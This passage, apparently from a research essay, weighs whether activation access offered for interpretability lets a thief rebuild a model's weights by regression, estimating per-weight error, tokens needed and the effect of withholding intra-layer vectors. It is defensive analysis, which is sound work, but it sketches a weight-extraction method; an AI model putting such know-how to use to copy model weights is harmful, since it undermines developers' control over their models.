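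It is less clear how well the resulting copy would work. An error of 6% to 13% per weight is similar to the error from storing weights in 4 bits, which models often tolerate, and the thief could repair some of the damage by training the copy on the original's text. But the errors pass through 32 layers, and the regression gives little information about directions that rarely vary in the thief's data. The calculation covers one matrix at a time, so only an experiment on a whole model could settle the question.

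The objection is much stronger if the interface returns only the residual stream between layers. The thief sees only a layer's input and output, with attention and non-linear units in between, and has to fit about 200 million weights at once. Even with exact activations, the thief needs about 50,000 tokens just to have as many equations as unknowns. With strong noise, the number of tokens needed could be far higher, and no simple formula gives it.

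Most probes and steering vectors, and many sparse autoencoders, need only the residual stream. Withholding the vectors inside each layer therefore denies a thief the easiest regression, even without added noise, and barely hinders these methods. It hinders circuit research more, because that work depends on seeing what the individual components do.
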